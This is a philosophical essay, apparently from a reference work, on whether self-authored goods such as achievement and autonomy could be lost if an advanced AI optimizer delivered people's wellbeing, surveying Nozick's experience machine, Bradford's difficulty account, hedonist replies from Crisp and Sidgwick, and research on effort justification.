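# Are achievement and autonomy dispensable? Skeptical replies to the objection that wellbeing cannot be delivered

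## Goods that a person must produce for herself

Wellbeing, in philosophy, is whatever makes a life go well for the person who lives it. Someone else could provide much of what people count as wellbeing, such as food, safety, relief from pain or a pleasant afternoon. But a few goods seem to require that a person produce them herself. Suppose that Ruth spends four years writing a novel and finishes it. Clara has the same plan and the same talent, but she never starts, because a computer system produces an identical novel for her. Readers like the two books equally well, but only Ruth has written a novel, and no improvement in the system could change that for Clara.

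A *self-authored good*, such as writing a novel, is a good that a person has only if she produces or chooses it herself. The main examples are achievement, which is a result that a person brings about competently through her own difficult activity, and autonomy, which is directing one's own life by one's own choices. An *optimizer* is a powerful system, such as an advanced AI, that arranges the world to score as high as possible on a set objective. It might give people a great deal of wellbeing without any effort or decision on their part, which is *optimizer-delivered wellbeing*. If achievement and autonomy are part of a good life, that kind of wellbeing is incomplete, which challenges the hope that machines might one day give everyone a good life. Skeptics reply that these goods are valuable only for the satisfaction they bring, or that people overrate them.

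Douglas Portmore (2007) argues in *Welfare, Achievement, and Self-Sacrifice* that a person has a goal, and not merely a desire, only if she intends to bring something about through her own efforts, and that she achieves it only if those efforts help to bring it about. Nobody else can therefore supply an achievement. If the thing comes about another way, Portmore calls it a windfall. In his example, someone founds a company to get rich, sees it go bankrupt, and then inherits millions from an uncle. He is rich, but he has not achieved his goal. Portmore takes this to follow from the meaning of the word "achievement", so the limit is logical, and even a more powerful optimizer could not overcome it. Clara's novel is a windfall in this sense. A person's efforts need to be only part of the cause, however, so Ruth's novel could still be an achievement if she had help from a teacher, an editor and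 a spelling checker.

Portmore also separates the achievement from the object of the goal, here the book and whatever it earns, and from the process, here Ruth's four years of practice and the skill she gained from them. The object and the process may each be good for Ruth in themselves, and Clara could enjoy the royalties as much as Ruth does. Achievement also differs from making a mark on the world. Alexander Fleming's accidental discovery that a mold kills bacteria changed medicine, yet Portmore classes it as a windfall, the result of careless handling of his cultures. Learning Latin is an achievement that may leave no mark. The worry about self-authored goods is therefore separate from the worry that machines will make human work useless to others.

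Autonomy depends on who does the choosing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry describes this good as the informed and reflective living of one's own life for oneself, and *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025), a paper on the risks of AI, links it to "self-authorship". If a well-informed system picked for Clara exactly the city, job and husband that she would have picked, she still would not have chosen them herself. Autonomy and achievement do not always go together, so a reply that works against one of these goods may fail against the other. A child whose parents force her to practice the violin six hours a day may achieve a great deal but direct very little of her life, while a man who freely decides to spend his retirement fishing off a pier directs his own life but may achieve little.

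### Nozick's three machines

The best-known thought experiment on the subject is in "The Experience Machine", a section of Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick imagined a person floating in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain, through which neuropsychologists give her any experiences she likes, such as writing a great novel or making a friend. She chooses two years of experiences at a time from a large library, then comes out for a few minutes or hours to choose the next two years. While she is inside, she believes that everything is really happening. Other people can plug in too, so nobody needs her to stay out. Nozick expected his readers to refuse, and he gave three reasons. People want to do certain things, not just experience doing them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, and he thought that someone who has floated in a tank for years isn't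 brave, kind or any other sort of person. Finally, the machine confines them to a human-made reality.

To meet the objection that the tank leaves people without a character, Nozick added a *transformation machine*, which turns a person into whatever sort of person she would like to be while leaving her the same individual. She could then actually be courageous and witty. Nozick thought it obvious that nobody would remake herself in this way and then climb into the tank, and he concluded that something must matter besides a person's experiences and what she is like. He considered whether people would refuse because the experiences might not match the person, but rejected this explanation because the designers could limit the tank to experiences that were possible for the sort of person inside.

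Perhaps, then, people want to make a difference to the world. Nozick imagined a *result machine* that produces in the world any result the person would have produced, and adds her contribution to any joint activity. A novel she would have written exists and has readers, and a bridge she would have helped to build stands, with her share of the work in it. Nozick found "their living of our lives for us" the most disturbing thing about all these machines. He suggested that people perhaps desire "to live (an active verb) ourselves", in contact with reality, which no machine can do for them.

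Nozick said little to develop an idea that so many people have since taken up. He came to it by asking whether animals' felt experiences are the only limit on what people may do to them, and he concluded that nobody could reasonably say so without first working out what else matters in human life. He also asked, in parentheses, why people want to do things when they could have the experience of doing them, but he did not answer that question there.

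The result machine is the closest of the three to an optimizer. The experience machine deceives its user and leaves the world outside the tank unchanged, and a defender of optimizers can fairly say that a good system would have neither fault. An optimizer that cures diseases and writes novels changes the actual world. The people it benefits are awake, live among other real people, and may know who did what, so complaints about illusion and the "indeterminate blob" in the tank do not apply to them. The remaining complaint is that they did not do it themselves. The match is not exact, because the result machine produces only what the person herself would have produced, so its output at least follows her plans and abilities. An optimizer works to a set objective and might write novels far better than any Clara could have written, so it would take her even further from authorship than Nozick's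 device would.

Ben Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, argues that Nozick used the imagined choice only to bring out an intuition, that plugging in would not be the best life for a person, and gave no further argument for it. Bramble rejects the reading on which Nozick infers that the machine is bad for people from the fact that they would refuse it. Someone might refuse because they fear wires in the skull, and this would not discredit the intuition. Nozick's later text supports Bramble. In *The Examined Life* (1989), Nozick wrote that connection to reality is important whether or not people desire it, and that this is why they desire it. Fred Feldman, a hedonist whom Bramble discusses, finds in Nozick's 1974 passage only a psychological claim about what people care about. Experiments can test what people actually choose when presented with the case.

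### Three theories of wellbeing

Whether Clara has lost anything depends on what wellbeing consists in. Philosophers usually sort the answers into three kinds, following Derek Parfit's *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (1984). All three concern *non-instrumental value*, the value a thing has for a person in itself, apart from what it leads to. Chris Heathwood's *Hedonism* (2013) contrasts this with the value of medicine, which is good to take only because of what it brings, such as health. Nobody in the dispute doubts that writing a novel can be useful in the way medicine is.

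*Hedonism* is the theory that only enjoyment benefits a person in itself and only suffering harms her in itself. Enjoyment covers more than bodily pleasure. Heathwood includes the pleasures of falling in love, solving a problem and being proud, so Ruth's delight in a finished chapter counts in full. The theory does not imply that people should aim at enjoyment, since some enjoy life most when they pursue other things for their own sakes. Hedonists can agree that achievement and freedom typically make lives better, but they hold that this value is instrumental. If Clara enjoys her life exactly as much as Ruth enjoys hers, a hedonist will judge them equally well off.

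According to the *desire-satisfaction theory*, a person benefits when what she wants comes about, whether or not she feels anything. Heathwood's *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* explains that she need not even know it has happened. Stated this way, the theory is too broad. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger who has an apparently fatal disease and strongly wanting him to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger recovers without Parfit knowing. It is hard to believe that this makes Parfit's own life go better, so he turned to a narrower version, the Success Theory, which counts only a person's desires about her own life. If Clara wanted the novel to exist, the system has given her what she wanted, but it has not if she wanted to write the novel herself. The experience machine would not satisfy that desire either, since it would only make her believe she had written it.

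An *objective-list theory* holds that several things benefit a person whether or not she enjoys or wants them. Parfit's sample list includes moral goodness, rational activity, the development of one's abilities, being a good parent, knowledge, and the awareness of true beauty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that autonomy can go on the list too. If the list includes achievement, Ruth may be better off than Clara even if they feel the same and Clara never cared about writing. But the theory does not require achievement to be on the list, which could contain only friendship, knowledge and beauty. A list theorist may also agree with a desire theorist about every case and still disagree about the reason. If a man's friends deceive him, the Success Theorist says this is bad for him because he does not want it, while the list theorist says he does not want it because it is bad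 for him. The same dispute arises over doing things for oneself.

### What "satisfaction" can mean

Skeptics often say that achievement is worth only the satisfaction it brings, but "satisfaction" has at least three senses. *Felt satisfaction* is a pleasant experience of contentment. *Desire satisfaction* occurs when what a person wants comes about, and it need not involve any experience. *Life satisfaction* is a person's overall rating of her life, which researchers usually collect on a scale from 0 to 10. In *Happiness and Well-Being*, Heathwood describes another common measure, devised by the psychologist Ed Diener, in which people rate how strongly they agree with statements such as "In most ways my life is close to my ideal". Life satisfaction is very different from a passing feeling. Heathwood's example is a dog that is plainly happy when a visitor arrives but has never considered its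 life as a whole. To measure feelings, researchers have to prompt people at random moments of the day and ask how they feel just then.

Contentment, life satisfaction and desire satisfaction often diverge. In the experience machine, a would-be novelist may feel content and rate her life a 9, though the thing she most wants has not happened. Parfit describes a father in exile who will never hear of his children again. Their lives go badly, partly because of mistakes he made in raising them, so his strong desire to be a successful parent is frustrated while his feelings stay the same. Conversely, a writer can finish the book she always meant to write and feel flat for a month. Life satisfaction and some desires both concern a person's life as a whole, but her rating of that life depends on what she believes about it. The father's rating would be too high by his own standard, because he doesn't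 know what happened to his children.

The skeptic's remark can therefore be read in several ways. If it is about felt satisfaction, it amounts to hedonism, and a machine could in principle supply all of a person's wellbeing. If it is about desire satisfaction, much depends on whether people want the results or want to produce them themselves. Evidence about life satisfaction concerns how people judge their lives, and a further argument is needed to show how well those lives are going.

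### The objection in four premises

The case against optimizer-delivered wellbeing rests on these claims:

(1) Some goods exist only through a person's own doing or choosing.

(2) These goods benefit her in themselves.

(3) The benefit is large next to what an optimizer could give her.

(4) An optimizer that delivers wellbeing would remove them.

Premises (1), (2) and (4) are enough to conclude that people would lose something. To conclude that the loss would be serious, an objector also needs (3). *When Autonomy Breaks* offers a very strong version of (3) for autonomy, claiming that its loss is an existential risk because it would turn human beings into something lesser, akin to slaves.

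Few skeptics dispute (1) for achievement, because it follows from the meaning of the word. It is easier to dispute for autonomy. A skeptic could hold that when people value autonomy, they are valuing a sense of control or a wide range of options, and that others can provide either.

Hedonists deny (2), as do list theorists who leave achievement and autonomy off their lists. For desire theorists, the answer depends on what the person wants. Doing a thing herself benefits her if she wants that for its own sake, but if she cares only about the result, she loses nothing when a system provides it. Heathwood notes that desire theorists can explain why knowledge and friendship look like objective goods by pointing out that virtually everyone wants them. They could say the same about achievement.

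Skeptics who call these goods overrated usually deny (3). They may accept that Ruth has something valuable that Clara lacks, but think it minor compared with good health, company and a long life without pain. In 1989 Nozick granted that happiness might be most of the story, even if not all of it, and asked how anyone could estimate the percentages. He concluded that happiness is only a small part of "the interesting story" because it played a small role in his reflections, but that is better evidence of what interested him than of how much anyone benefits.

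One can also accept everything up to (4) and stop there. An optimizer might leave people plenty to do and decide, particularly if its objective included promoting achievement and autonomy. Bramble similarly argues that the designers of Nozick's experience machine could improve the options that appear to a person inside it and let her choose among them. She would then exercise a kind of free will, although Nozick supposed that she would make no choices. Her options would still be illusory, but an optimizer in the actual world could offer people real ones.

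## Whether difficulty makes an achievement valuable

The case against optimizer-delivered wellbeing depends on the premise that having written her novel is good for Ruth in itself. Jeff Behrends, a philosopher at Harvard, told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that on nearly all the main rival theories, a typical good human life involves a struggle for achievement. Hedonists can accept that claim too, so it is weaker than the premise. An objective-list theorist can put achievement on the list, but that does not explain why it belongs there. Gwen Bradford's book *Achievement* (2015) offers the most developed explanation, and most later work on the subject builds on or attacks it.

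### Bradford's account

Bradford (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, defines an achievement as a difficult and competent process that culminates in a product. The product may be a separate thing, such as a novel, or the activity itself, such as a run. Difficulty is a matter of effort and varies from person to person. Tying shoelaces is easy for most people, but it can be an achievement for a man with one arm. Von Kriegstein (2016), in *Review of Gwen Bradford*, describes two thresholds that her book adds. First, only intense effort counts, since otherwise a very long, undemanding task could count as harder than a short, exhausting one. Second, the amount of intense effort required for an activity to be difficult depends on the kind of activity, so a board game requires less than a marathon.

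Competence means, roughly, that the person knows what she is doing. In *Failure*, Bradford describes a man who has never golfed. He swings wildly while facing the wrong way, and a bird catches the ball and drops it in the hole. He has achieved nothing, however hard he swung. But Bradford allows achievements to involve a good deal of luck, and she counts the development of penicillin as one.

Bradford explains why such a thing would be good by appealing to *perfectionism*, a theory rooted in Aristotle which says that exercising characteristic human capacities is good in itself. Nearly all perfectionists include rationality among these capacities, and Bradford adds the will. Doing something difficult exercises the will, and doing it competently exercises rationality. She also argues that exercising both in a single process is worth more than exercising each to the same degree separately. On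 her view, every achievement therefore has what she calls essential value, which increases with the difficulty of the task, other things being equal. A valuable product can make an achievement better overall, but the achievement keeps its essential value even if its product is worthless.

Her best-known example is Mount Everest. Being on top of a mountain has no value in itself, and a passenger who arrives by helicopter gets the same result as a climber. On what Bradford calls the Simple Product view, an achievement is worth only as much as its product, so the climber would have wasted her effort. Someone might answer that the climb is itself the valuable product, because it displays tenacity, strength or courage. Hirji (2018) reports in *Not Always Worth the Effort* that Bradford replies that all these explanations ultimately rely on difficulty.

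She also imagines two men, Smith and Jones, who write equally good novels. Smith has the usual mix of good and bad weeks. Jones's house burns down, destroying months of his work, his dog dies, his wife leaves him and he suffers from severe depression, yet he finishes the book. Bradford thinks Jones's achievement is better and, since the novels are equally good, concludes that the extra difficulty explains why. Dunkle (2019), in *The Competition Account of Achievement-Value*, recounts a third case, a Utopia where people can get everything they need at the touch of a button and cure boredom with a pill. Bradford expects that they would still find ways to make their lives harder, and she infers that difficult activities are worth choosing for their own sake.

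A skeptic can resist each of these inferences. The climber may have had a better time than the passenger. A pill that removes boredom does not provide the pleasure of being absorbed in something hard, so people in Utopia might add difficulties to get that pleasure. And a reader can admire Jones greatly without thinking that his life went better than Smith's in any respect. Hirji says that she and Bradford's book are both concerned with value, and she leaves open how that value bears on wellbeing. The objection about optimizers needs the further claim that the achievement is good for the achiever. Bradford makes that claim in *Failure*, where she writes that people fare better to the extent that they exercise their fundamental capacities. But the example of Jones does little to support the claim.

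### Needless difficulty

Suppose two chemists discover the same cure by the same method. Ines has a good laboratory. Tom's freezer breaks down every month and ruins his samples, so he must work twice as hard. Their patients recover equally well. Bradford's account implies that Tom's achievement has more essential value. If achievements benefit the achiever, it also implies that Tom was better off in one way because his freezer was faulty.

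Dunkle discusses a purer case, in which a writer injects capsaicin, the compound that makes chili peppers burn, under his skin before writing an essay. Bradford replies that achievement is only one good among many, so other considerations will often outweigh whatever the extra difficulty adds, and that needless difficulty tends to make people less competent. As Dunkle points out, neither reply covers a writer who works just as well in pain, and Bradford's account implies that the injection makes his essay a greater achievement.

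Bradford accepts something similar about laundry. In her view, washing clothes in a basin with a washboard is an achievement because it is difficult, and part of the reason not to do it is that people have more valuable achievements to pursue. She thinks hobbies make this less strange than it sounds, since people bake bread and brew beer when they could easily buy better. But people tend to keep up the difficult hobbies they enjoy, so hobbies cannot show that difficulty is worth having without enjoyment.

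Hassan (2015), in *Gwen Bradford, Achievement*, suggests separating the difficulties that belong to a task from those that merely get in the way. Weightlifters add weight to the bar to make their sport harder, but they don't numb their fingers for the same purpose. Tennis players may deserve no extra admiration for playing on a run-down court with bad racquets, though this makes the match harder. On this view, the chemistry adds to Tom's achievement but the freezer does not. It is hard to say, however, which obstacles belong to a task. Thin air on Everest is part of the challenge for a climber but a nuisance for someone who only wants the view.

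In *Effort and Achievement*, von Kriegstein (2017) proposes a different test, based on the person's beliefs, and argues that effort adds nothing if she thinks it makes no positive difference to her chances of success. The capsaicin then adds nothing, and neither does the effort of someone who carries on with a method after deciding that it won't work. Tom's repeated experiments still count, because without them he would have had no cure. But if a colleague had told him about a spare freezer next door and he had stubbornly kept using his own, the same nights in the laboratory would no longer have counted. Von Kriegstein accepts that people's beliefs about their efforts affect how much they achieve, but a skeptic may doubt that a benefit to Tom could depend on whether he had heard about the spare freezer.

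Dunkle's own proposal is to measure difficulty by how hard the average competitor would have to work to do the same thing. A private handicap such as capsaicin then adds no difficulty, but a handicap shared by all competitors does, so the arbitrary rules of baseball can make hitting a double an achievement. This handles Tom's case neatly, but it makes the value of his discovery to him depend on how hard other chemists would have found it.

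### Whether gifted people achieve less

Bradford's account also has an awkward implication about talent. The violinist Jascha Heifetz could play Paganini's famously hard caprices without effort. Bradford concludes that playing them is not an achievement for Heifetz, although it would be for most violinists. Von Kriegstein (2019), in *On Being Difficult*, calls this view of achievement "oddly egalitarian". Pointing to Heifetz's years of practice does not fully solve the problem. The soccer player Lionel Messi trained very hard, but some semi-professional surely trained as hard and became only mediocre, and Messi still achieves more on the field.

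Von Kriegstein concludes that at least two things can make an achievement greater. One is the share of her own resources that a person uses, which he calculates by dividing the effort she put in by the most she could have put in between adopting the goal and the last moment she could still have reached it. This explains why swimming 1,000 meters is more of an achievement for a third-grader than for the Olympic champion Michael Phelps. The other is how likely an average adult would be to fail, and by that measure Phelps is far ahead. The two measures can rank achievements differently. In one of his examples, a dying boy asks his father to turn a tree into firewood and build a bonfire, and asks his mother to hit two home runs in her softball game. The father's task takes more effort, but the mother is less likely to succeed.

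Hirji objects that Bradford makes too much depend on a single capacity, the will. She adapts a story from Virginia Woolf about two equally talented poets in Elizabethan England. William goes to school and then to London, where he writes masterpieces. His sister Judith has to do the housework, marries against her will, and writes middling sonnets on scraps of paper. If Judith struggled more, Bradford's account gives her poems the greater essential value. It also implies that they would have had less of this value if she had lived a fairer life and written much better poetry with less trouble. Hirji finds this hard to believe because Judith, despite her great strength of will, never got to use her full talent as a poet.

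On this approach, a violinist like Heifetz who has practiced for months may be proud precisely because he played without strain, since the ease shows how far he has developed his skill. But training cannot be the whole achievement. Hirji says that if he injures his wrist just before the concert, he has achieved less than if he had played. She therefore keeps Bradford's competence condition but replaces difficulty with the requirement that the activity "tests the limit of an agent's perfectionist capacity". The capacities she suggests are practical and theoretical reason, creativity, physical ability and, plausibly, the will.

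Hirji's account gives better answers about Heifetz and Judith, but she admits that "testing the limit" is vague. She thinks "sufficient effort" is just as vague. Her account also gives no single ranking when capacities conflict. Judith, for example, achieved more than William in terms of will but less in terms of creativity. Working out how much Clara loses by not writing her novel would require such a ranking, as well as a way to compare achievement with health and company.

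### How much the product contributes

The Simple Product view is most plausible when the product is a cure. If someone cures a terrible disease, people are glad mostly because patients recover. But that benefit goes to the patients, and they would be just as well off if a machine had found the cure. The view can explain why people value great discoveries, but it implies that the discoverer gets no special benefit from having made one.

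Leaving the product out altogether also causes problems. A brilliantly planned art theft is difficult and competent, so Bradford counts it as an achievement with some essential value, even though what it produces is bad. According to von Kriegstein's review, James Griffin holds instead that something clearly bad cannot be an achievement at all. Success raises a similar problem. Two researchers may reason equally well and try equally hard, yet one may fail through bad luck. Von Kriegstein points out in *Perfection and Success* that both have exercised the same capacities to the same degree, so perfectionism does not explain why succeeding is better.

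In *Failure*, Bradford later holds that capacities have purposes. The purpose of practical reason is to attain ends, and attaining them adds value beyond the exercise of the capacity. Von Kriegstein objects that this sort of adjustment weakens the usual argument for perfectionism, that the theory explains why achievement and knowledge belong on a list of goods. If philosophers adjust the theory until it produces the list they wanted, its fit with the list is no evidence for the theory.

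### If machines could make every product

Suppose an optimizer could produce any novel, cure or bridge at least as well as people can. On the Simple Product view, human achievement would add nothing that the optimizer could not supply. Bradford's account would be almost unaffected. Helicopters can already carry passengers up mountains, but this doesn't make climbing easier for those who climb. If Ruth writes her book although a system could have written it, she exercises her will and her reason as much as before. On Bradford's account, people would lose essential value only if they stopped making the effort, as Clara did. *Achievement and Enhancement* (Forsberg and Skelton 2019), which discusses drugs that improve people's abilities, makes the related point that running shoes and tutors reduce effort too, and that people whose old tasks have become easy can take on harder ones.

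Hirji's account also survives. It requires William's poems to test the limit of his abilities, but they don't have to be the best available. Judith lacked time, teaching and freedom from chores. An optimizer could provide all three, so on this account it might increase human achievement.

On views that discount needless effort, the system is more likely to make Ruth's achievement less valuable. On von Kriegstein's test, this depends largely on her goal. If she only wants the novel to exist, and knows that the system would produce it at a keystroke, her four years of work look wasted. If she wants to write a novel herself, her effort is as necessary as ever, much as the rules of a game make its obstacles necessary for the players. His measure of the risk of failure gives the same answer only if the average adult has to work unaided. Dunkle compares people with others doing the same sort of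 thing, so if most authors came to use the system, writing without it might count as a private handicap, like the capsaicin.

Intermediate views require a worthwhile end as well as difficulty. Big Think's *Why AI could transform all jobs into BS* presents the Oxford ethicist John Tasioulas's concern that AI could take away opportunities for "striving and succeeding", where achievement means meeting difficult challenges for a worthwhile end. A new cure is a worthwhile end, but it is less clear that finding one is worthwhile if a machine would have found it the same day.

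Lee Sedol's case suggests that some achievers care about more than effort and skill. Karlan's *Human Achievement and Artificial Intelligence* describes how the Go grandmaster retired from professional play and blamed programs such as AlphaGo for weakening his will to compete at a high level. By Bradford's measure, his games were as valuable as ever. Perhaps he misjudged their value, or perhaps he wanted to be the best, a position that only one player can hold and that machines can certainly take away.

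### Why people might overvalue effort

A skeptic can also try to explain why people admire effort so much. One explanation is *effort justification*, the tendency to value something more because one has suffered or worked for it. For *The Effect of Severity of Initiation on Liking for a Group* (1959), Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills recruited 63 college women for a discussion group on sex. To get in, some had to read obscene words and explicit passages aloud to a male experimenter. Others read a few milder words or nothing at all. Everyone then listened to a deliberately dull discussion of animal behavior and rated the discussion and its speakers. The total ratings averaged about 195 after the severe initiation, 171 after the mild one and 170 without any. Aronson and Mills reasoned that the women who went through the severe initiation were uncomfortable at having endured it for such a dull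 group, and relieved the discomfort by thinking better of the group.

The explicit passages might have affected the women in other ways, such as by exciting them, so Harold Gerard and Grover Mathewson (1966) used electric shocks instead in *The Effects of Severity of Initiation on Liking for a Group*. Severe shocks made women like a dull group more when the shocks were a condition of joining it, but not when they were part of a supposedly separate experiment. The broader theory, cognitive dissonance, did less well in a large test of another of its predictions. In a study of 4,898 participants across 39 laboratories, David Vaidis and colleagues (2024) asked some people to write essays against their own opinions and others to write on a neutral topic. People given a choice about arguing against their opinions did not change their minds more than those given little choice, although both groups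 changed their minds more than those who wrote on a neutral topic.

People also like things they have put together themselves. In *The IKEA Effect* (2012), Michael Norton, Daniel Mochon and Dan Ariely had some participants assemble a plain storage box and others inspect a pre-assembled one. The builders offered an average of 78 cents for their box and the others 48 cents. In a further experiment, people who finished a box bid $1.46, while those who had to stop before the last steps bid 59 cents, so work added little to the price unless people finished the box. Lauren Marsh, Patricia Kanngiesser and Bruce Hood (2018) found the same preference in five- and six-year-olds, but the amount of effort the children put in made no difference. The children may have valued having made the thing, however easily, which is closer to authorship than to difficulty.

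Michael Inzlicht, Amitai Shenhav and Christopher Olivola reviewed this and related research in *The Effort Paradox* (2018). People and other animals generally avoid effort when they can get the same reward without it, but effort can also make the reward seem better, and people sometimes seek effort out. One possible reason is that effort so often comes before a reward that it becomes rewarding itself. Some of the animal evidence is weak. One team reported that pigeons preferred a signal earned with 20 pecks to one earned with a single peck, but Marco Vasconcelos and colleagues (2007) failed to reproduce the result. Von Kriegstein cites John Nicholls's finding that people find success more satisfying when it took effort, except in competition, where they prize effortless success.

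These findings bear only indirectly on Bradford's examples. They mostly concern how people value a group or a box after working for it, whereas Bradford allows that the product may be worthless. Her readers also did none of Jones's work and have no suffering of their own to justify. A closer parallel is *The Effort Heuristic* (2004), in which Justin Kruger and colleagues found that people rated a poem more highly if they believed the poet had spent 18 hours on it instead of four. Replications by Ignazio Ziano and colleagues (2023) had mixed results.

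A complete psychological explanation of why people value effort would not by itself show that effort has no value. Love makes parents believe that their children's lives matter, and that belief is true. To discredit a belief by its cause, a skeptic has to show that the cause would have produced the belief whether or not it was true, and that nothing else supports it. Effort justification meets the first condition fairly well, since it made women overrate a group that Aronson and Mills had designed to be boring. Roger Crisp, a hedonist, makes a similar argument from evolution. Both arguments give people reason to put less trust in their admiration for Jones as evidence that difficulty is good. Neither bears on the perfectionist's claim that exercising human capacities is good in itself.

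## The hedonist case that achievement and autonomy matter only as enjoyed

On the hedonist view, writing a novel benefited Ruth only by making her life more enjoyable. The nineteenth-century utilitarian John Stuart Mill made the general claim that happiness is the only thing desirable as an end and that everything else is desirable as a means to it (quoted in Sumner 1996). By happiness he meant pleasure and the absence of pain.

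In *Methods of Ethics*, Henry Sidgwick, another utilitarian, considers people who value knowledge, beauty, virtue and freedom independently of pleasure. He thinks that when people "sit down in a cool hour", they can justify the importance of these ideals only by how much they contribute to happiness. He then claims that ordinary opinion commends the ideals roughly in proportion to the pleasure they produce. For example, people honor a science most once it has proved useful, and they tend to complain of wasted effort if it seems to have no use. Freedom is the ideal on his list closest to autonomy, and he finds it paradoxical to suppose that people would still think any degree of it desirable if they were certain that it did nothing for the general happiness.

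Sidgwick admitted that his appeal to ordinary opinion could not be fully convincing, since several cultivated people disagreed with it. We also learn little from ordinary opinion about how much an achievement benefits the achiever. A useful discovery makes many other people happy, so the honor a scientist receives is poor evidence of how much the discovery benefited her. And if people tend to enjoy what is good for them, value and enjoyment would roughly match even if hedonism were false.

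Sidgwick also argued that anyone who recognizes several ultimate goods needs a common standard for weighing them against one another and against happiness, and he could not find one. Hirji's account of achievement has a similar problem when a person's capacities conflict. But a theory can be true and still be hard to apply, and it isn't easy to measure one enjoyment against another either.

### Crisp's three lives

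Roger Crisp developed the hedonist case in *Hedonism Reconsidered* (2003), a draft for a workshop on wellbeing that he published three years later. The draft aims only to show that hedonism is a reasonable view and not clearly implausible.

Crisp does not ask whether people would enter Nozick's experience machine. Hawkins (2016), in *The Experience Machine and the Experience Requirement*, explains why that choice is hard to interpret. People want things other than their own welfare, so they might refuse the machine even if it would be best for them. Hawkins herself would refuse because she would never learn what happened to the people she loves, and she would want to know this whether or not it was good for her. Crisp instead compares three lives that nobody has to choose:

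- P writes a great novel, makes scientific discoveries, is kind and brave, and makes her major decisions for herself. She enjoys all of it.
- Q spends her whole life connected to a machine that replays P's experiences to her, so the two lives feel exactly the same.
- R does everything that P does, but without any enjoyment or suffering. Perhaps she works out of duty, or because she thinks the work is objectively good.

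Hedonism implies that P and Q are equally well off, and Crisp expects most people to recoil from this. Some philosophers accept it. Theunissen describes Richard Kraut's (2018) view that wellbeing consists entirely of experiences and that an illusory experience is no worse for a person in itself. On that view, whether anyone reads the books an author spent her best years writing makes no difference to the quality of her life. Bramble (2016), in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, finds it hard to have clear intuitions about such a pair. Since there seems to be only one stream of experiences, he is tempted to think there is only one person.

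A reader may be sure that P is better off than Q, but achievement may not be the reason. Q lacks an achievement, but she also has false beliefs about nearly everything in her life, and her friends do not exist. Clara has neither of these problems. A fairer test would compare two people who enjoy their lives equally and know the truth about them, but only one of whom has achieved anything. Readers may be much less sure that the achiever is better off than they are about P and Q.

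The two versions of Crisp's paper give different accounts of enjoyment. In the draft, a person enjoys an experience if, while having it, she wants it because of how it feels, so enjoyable experiences need not have any feeling in common. In the published version, *Hedonism Reconsidered*, Crisp (2006) rejects such accounts and defends the older view that enjoyment has a special "feeling tone". This difference affects what he can say about R.

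### Enjoyment, usefulness and evolution

In the draft, Crisp offers seven replies to people who think P better off than Q. He first points out that the goods on Nozick's list all involve experiences that people tend to enjoy. A novelist can enjoy writing and looking back on her work, and someone who runs her own life can take satisfaction in doing so. People who admire P's life may therefore be responding partly to its pleasures. But Q has the same pleasures, so they cannot explain why P seems better off, and Crisp accepts that he needs to say more.

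Ruth is delighted with her book partly because she thinks it was worth writing. *Hedonism reconsidered — again* defends a theory on which pleasure is a consciousness of the good, and concludes that pleasure cannot be the only thing good in itself. If that is right, Ruth's delight is a response to value her achievement already had. A hedonist can answer that people often take delight in things that do nothing else for them. A soccer fan may be overjoyed by a goal, but it is hard to see how the goal improves his life apart from giving him that joy.

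Crisp next appeals to the *paradox of hedonism*, the observation that people often get less enjoyment if they aim at it directly. Sidgwick noted that the pleasures of study and art come to people who are absorbed in the work and forget themselves. Crisp compares this to the way consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, can still favor a firm rule against lying, because people who follow it usually produce better results than people who calculate each time. In the same way, pursuing achievement and independence for their own sakes may be a good policy for someone who wants an enjoyable life. Rawlette (2010) adds that if people do best by treating other things as valuable in themselves, hedonism may justify their doing so, and their apparently anti-hedonist intuitions are then poor evidence against hedonism.

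However, a belief can be useful without being true. The policy also seems irrelevant to Q, whose machine guarantees her enjoyment whatever she pursues, yet she still seems worse off than P. Rawlette replies that intuitions do not always respond to what a thought experiment stipulates. Someone may accept that the machine works perfectly and still react to it as they would to a real machine. This reply gives people a good reason to be less confident in their judgment about Q, but not a reason to think that P and Q are equally well off, because we would expect the same judgment if achievement really were good in itself. The policy also depends on effort and choice being the best available route to enjoyment, which might no longer be true if an optimizer could produce enjoyment directly.

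Crisp's third reply is an evolutionary explanation of why people prize achievement. Among hunter-gatherers, those who brought back the most food would probably have received a larger share of it, along with esteem and status. Children learn their values from the people around them, so admiration for achievement could have spread whether or not achievement was good for the achiever. Crisp repeated the argument in his 2006 book *Reasons and the Good*, where he conceded that the explanation alone could not discredit achievement but suggested that valuing it might be a kind of "collective bad faith".

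Fletcher (2007), in *Wrongness, Welfarism and Evolution*, replies that Crisp's evolutionary argument against the value of achievement counts equally against pleasure. Early humans who enjoyed eating, sex and hunting would have done more of these things and left more descendants. The same is true of intellectual pleasures, since people who enjoyed learning about their surroundings would have understood them better. Fletcher adds that valuing pleasure, and not just feeling it, was an advantage. Crisp therefore needs to explain why an evolutionary origin would cast doubt on the value of achievement but not on the value of pleasure, and Fletcher cannot see how he could do so without assuming his conclusion.

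Evolution also gave people the ability to do arithmetic, and nobody doubts on that account that 7 + 5 = 12. In *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism*, Singer and de Lazari-Radek (2016) explain why moral beliefs are different. A capacity for mathematics that produced false answers would not have helped anyone survive, whereas having only true moral principles gives no such advantage. They are hedonists, and they are writing here about morality. But if beliefs about what makes a life go well are like moral beliefs in this respect, the comparison with arithmetic defends neither the value of achievement nor the value of pleasure.

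Crisp's draft gives a partial answer, which is that the value of pleasure seems less contingent and depends less on other people's opinions. He thinks some cultures developed without the individuality that Nozick's goods involve, whereas all human beings have always sought pleasure and avoided pain. But he gives no examples of such cultures, and a culture with little interest in individual distinction could still prize a successful group hunt. Fletcher's explanation also predicts that everyone will seek pleasure, because natural selection gave everyone the capacity for it, so the fact that they do is not independent evidence of its value.

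A hedonist would do better to appeal to experience. Someone with a toothache can tell that it is bad from how it feels, without relying on an inherited belief. We cannot tell in quite this way that achievement is good. But this appeal supports only the claim that pleasure and pain matter. Nearly all of Crisp's opponents accept that claim and disagree with him about whether anything else matters.

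### Perspective, agency and free will

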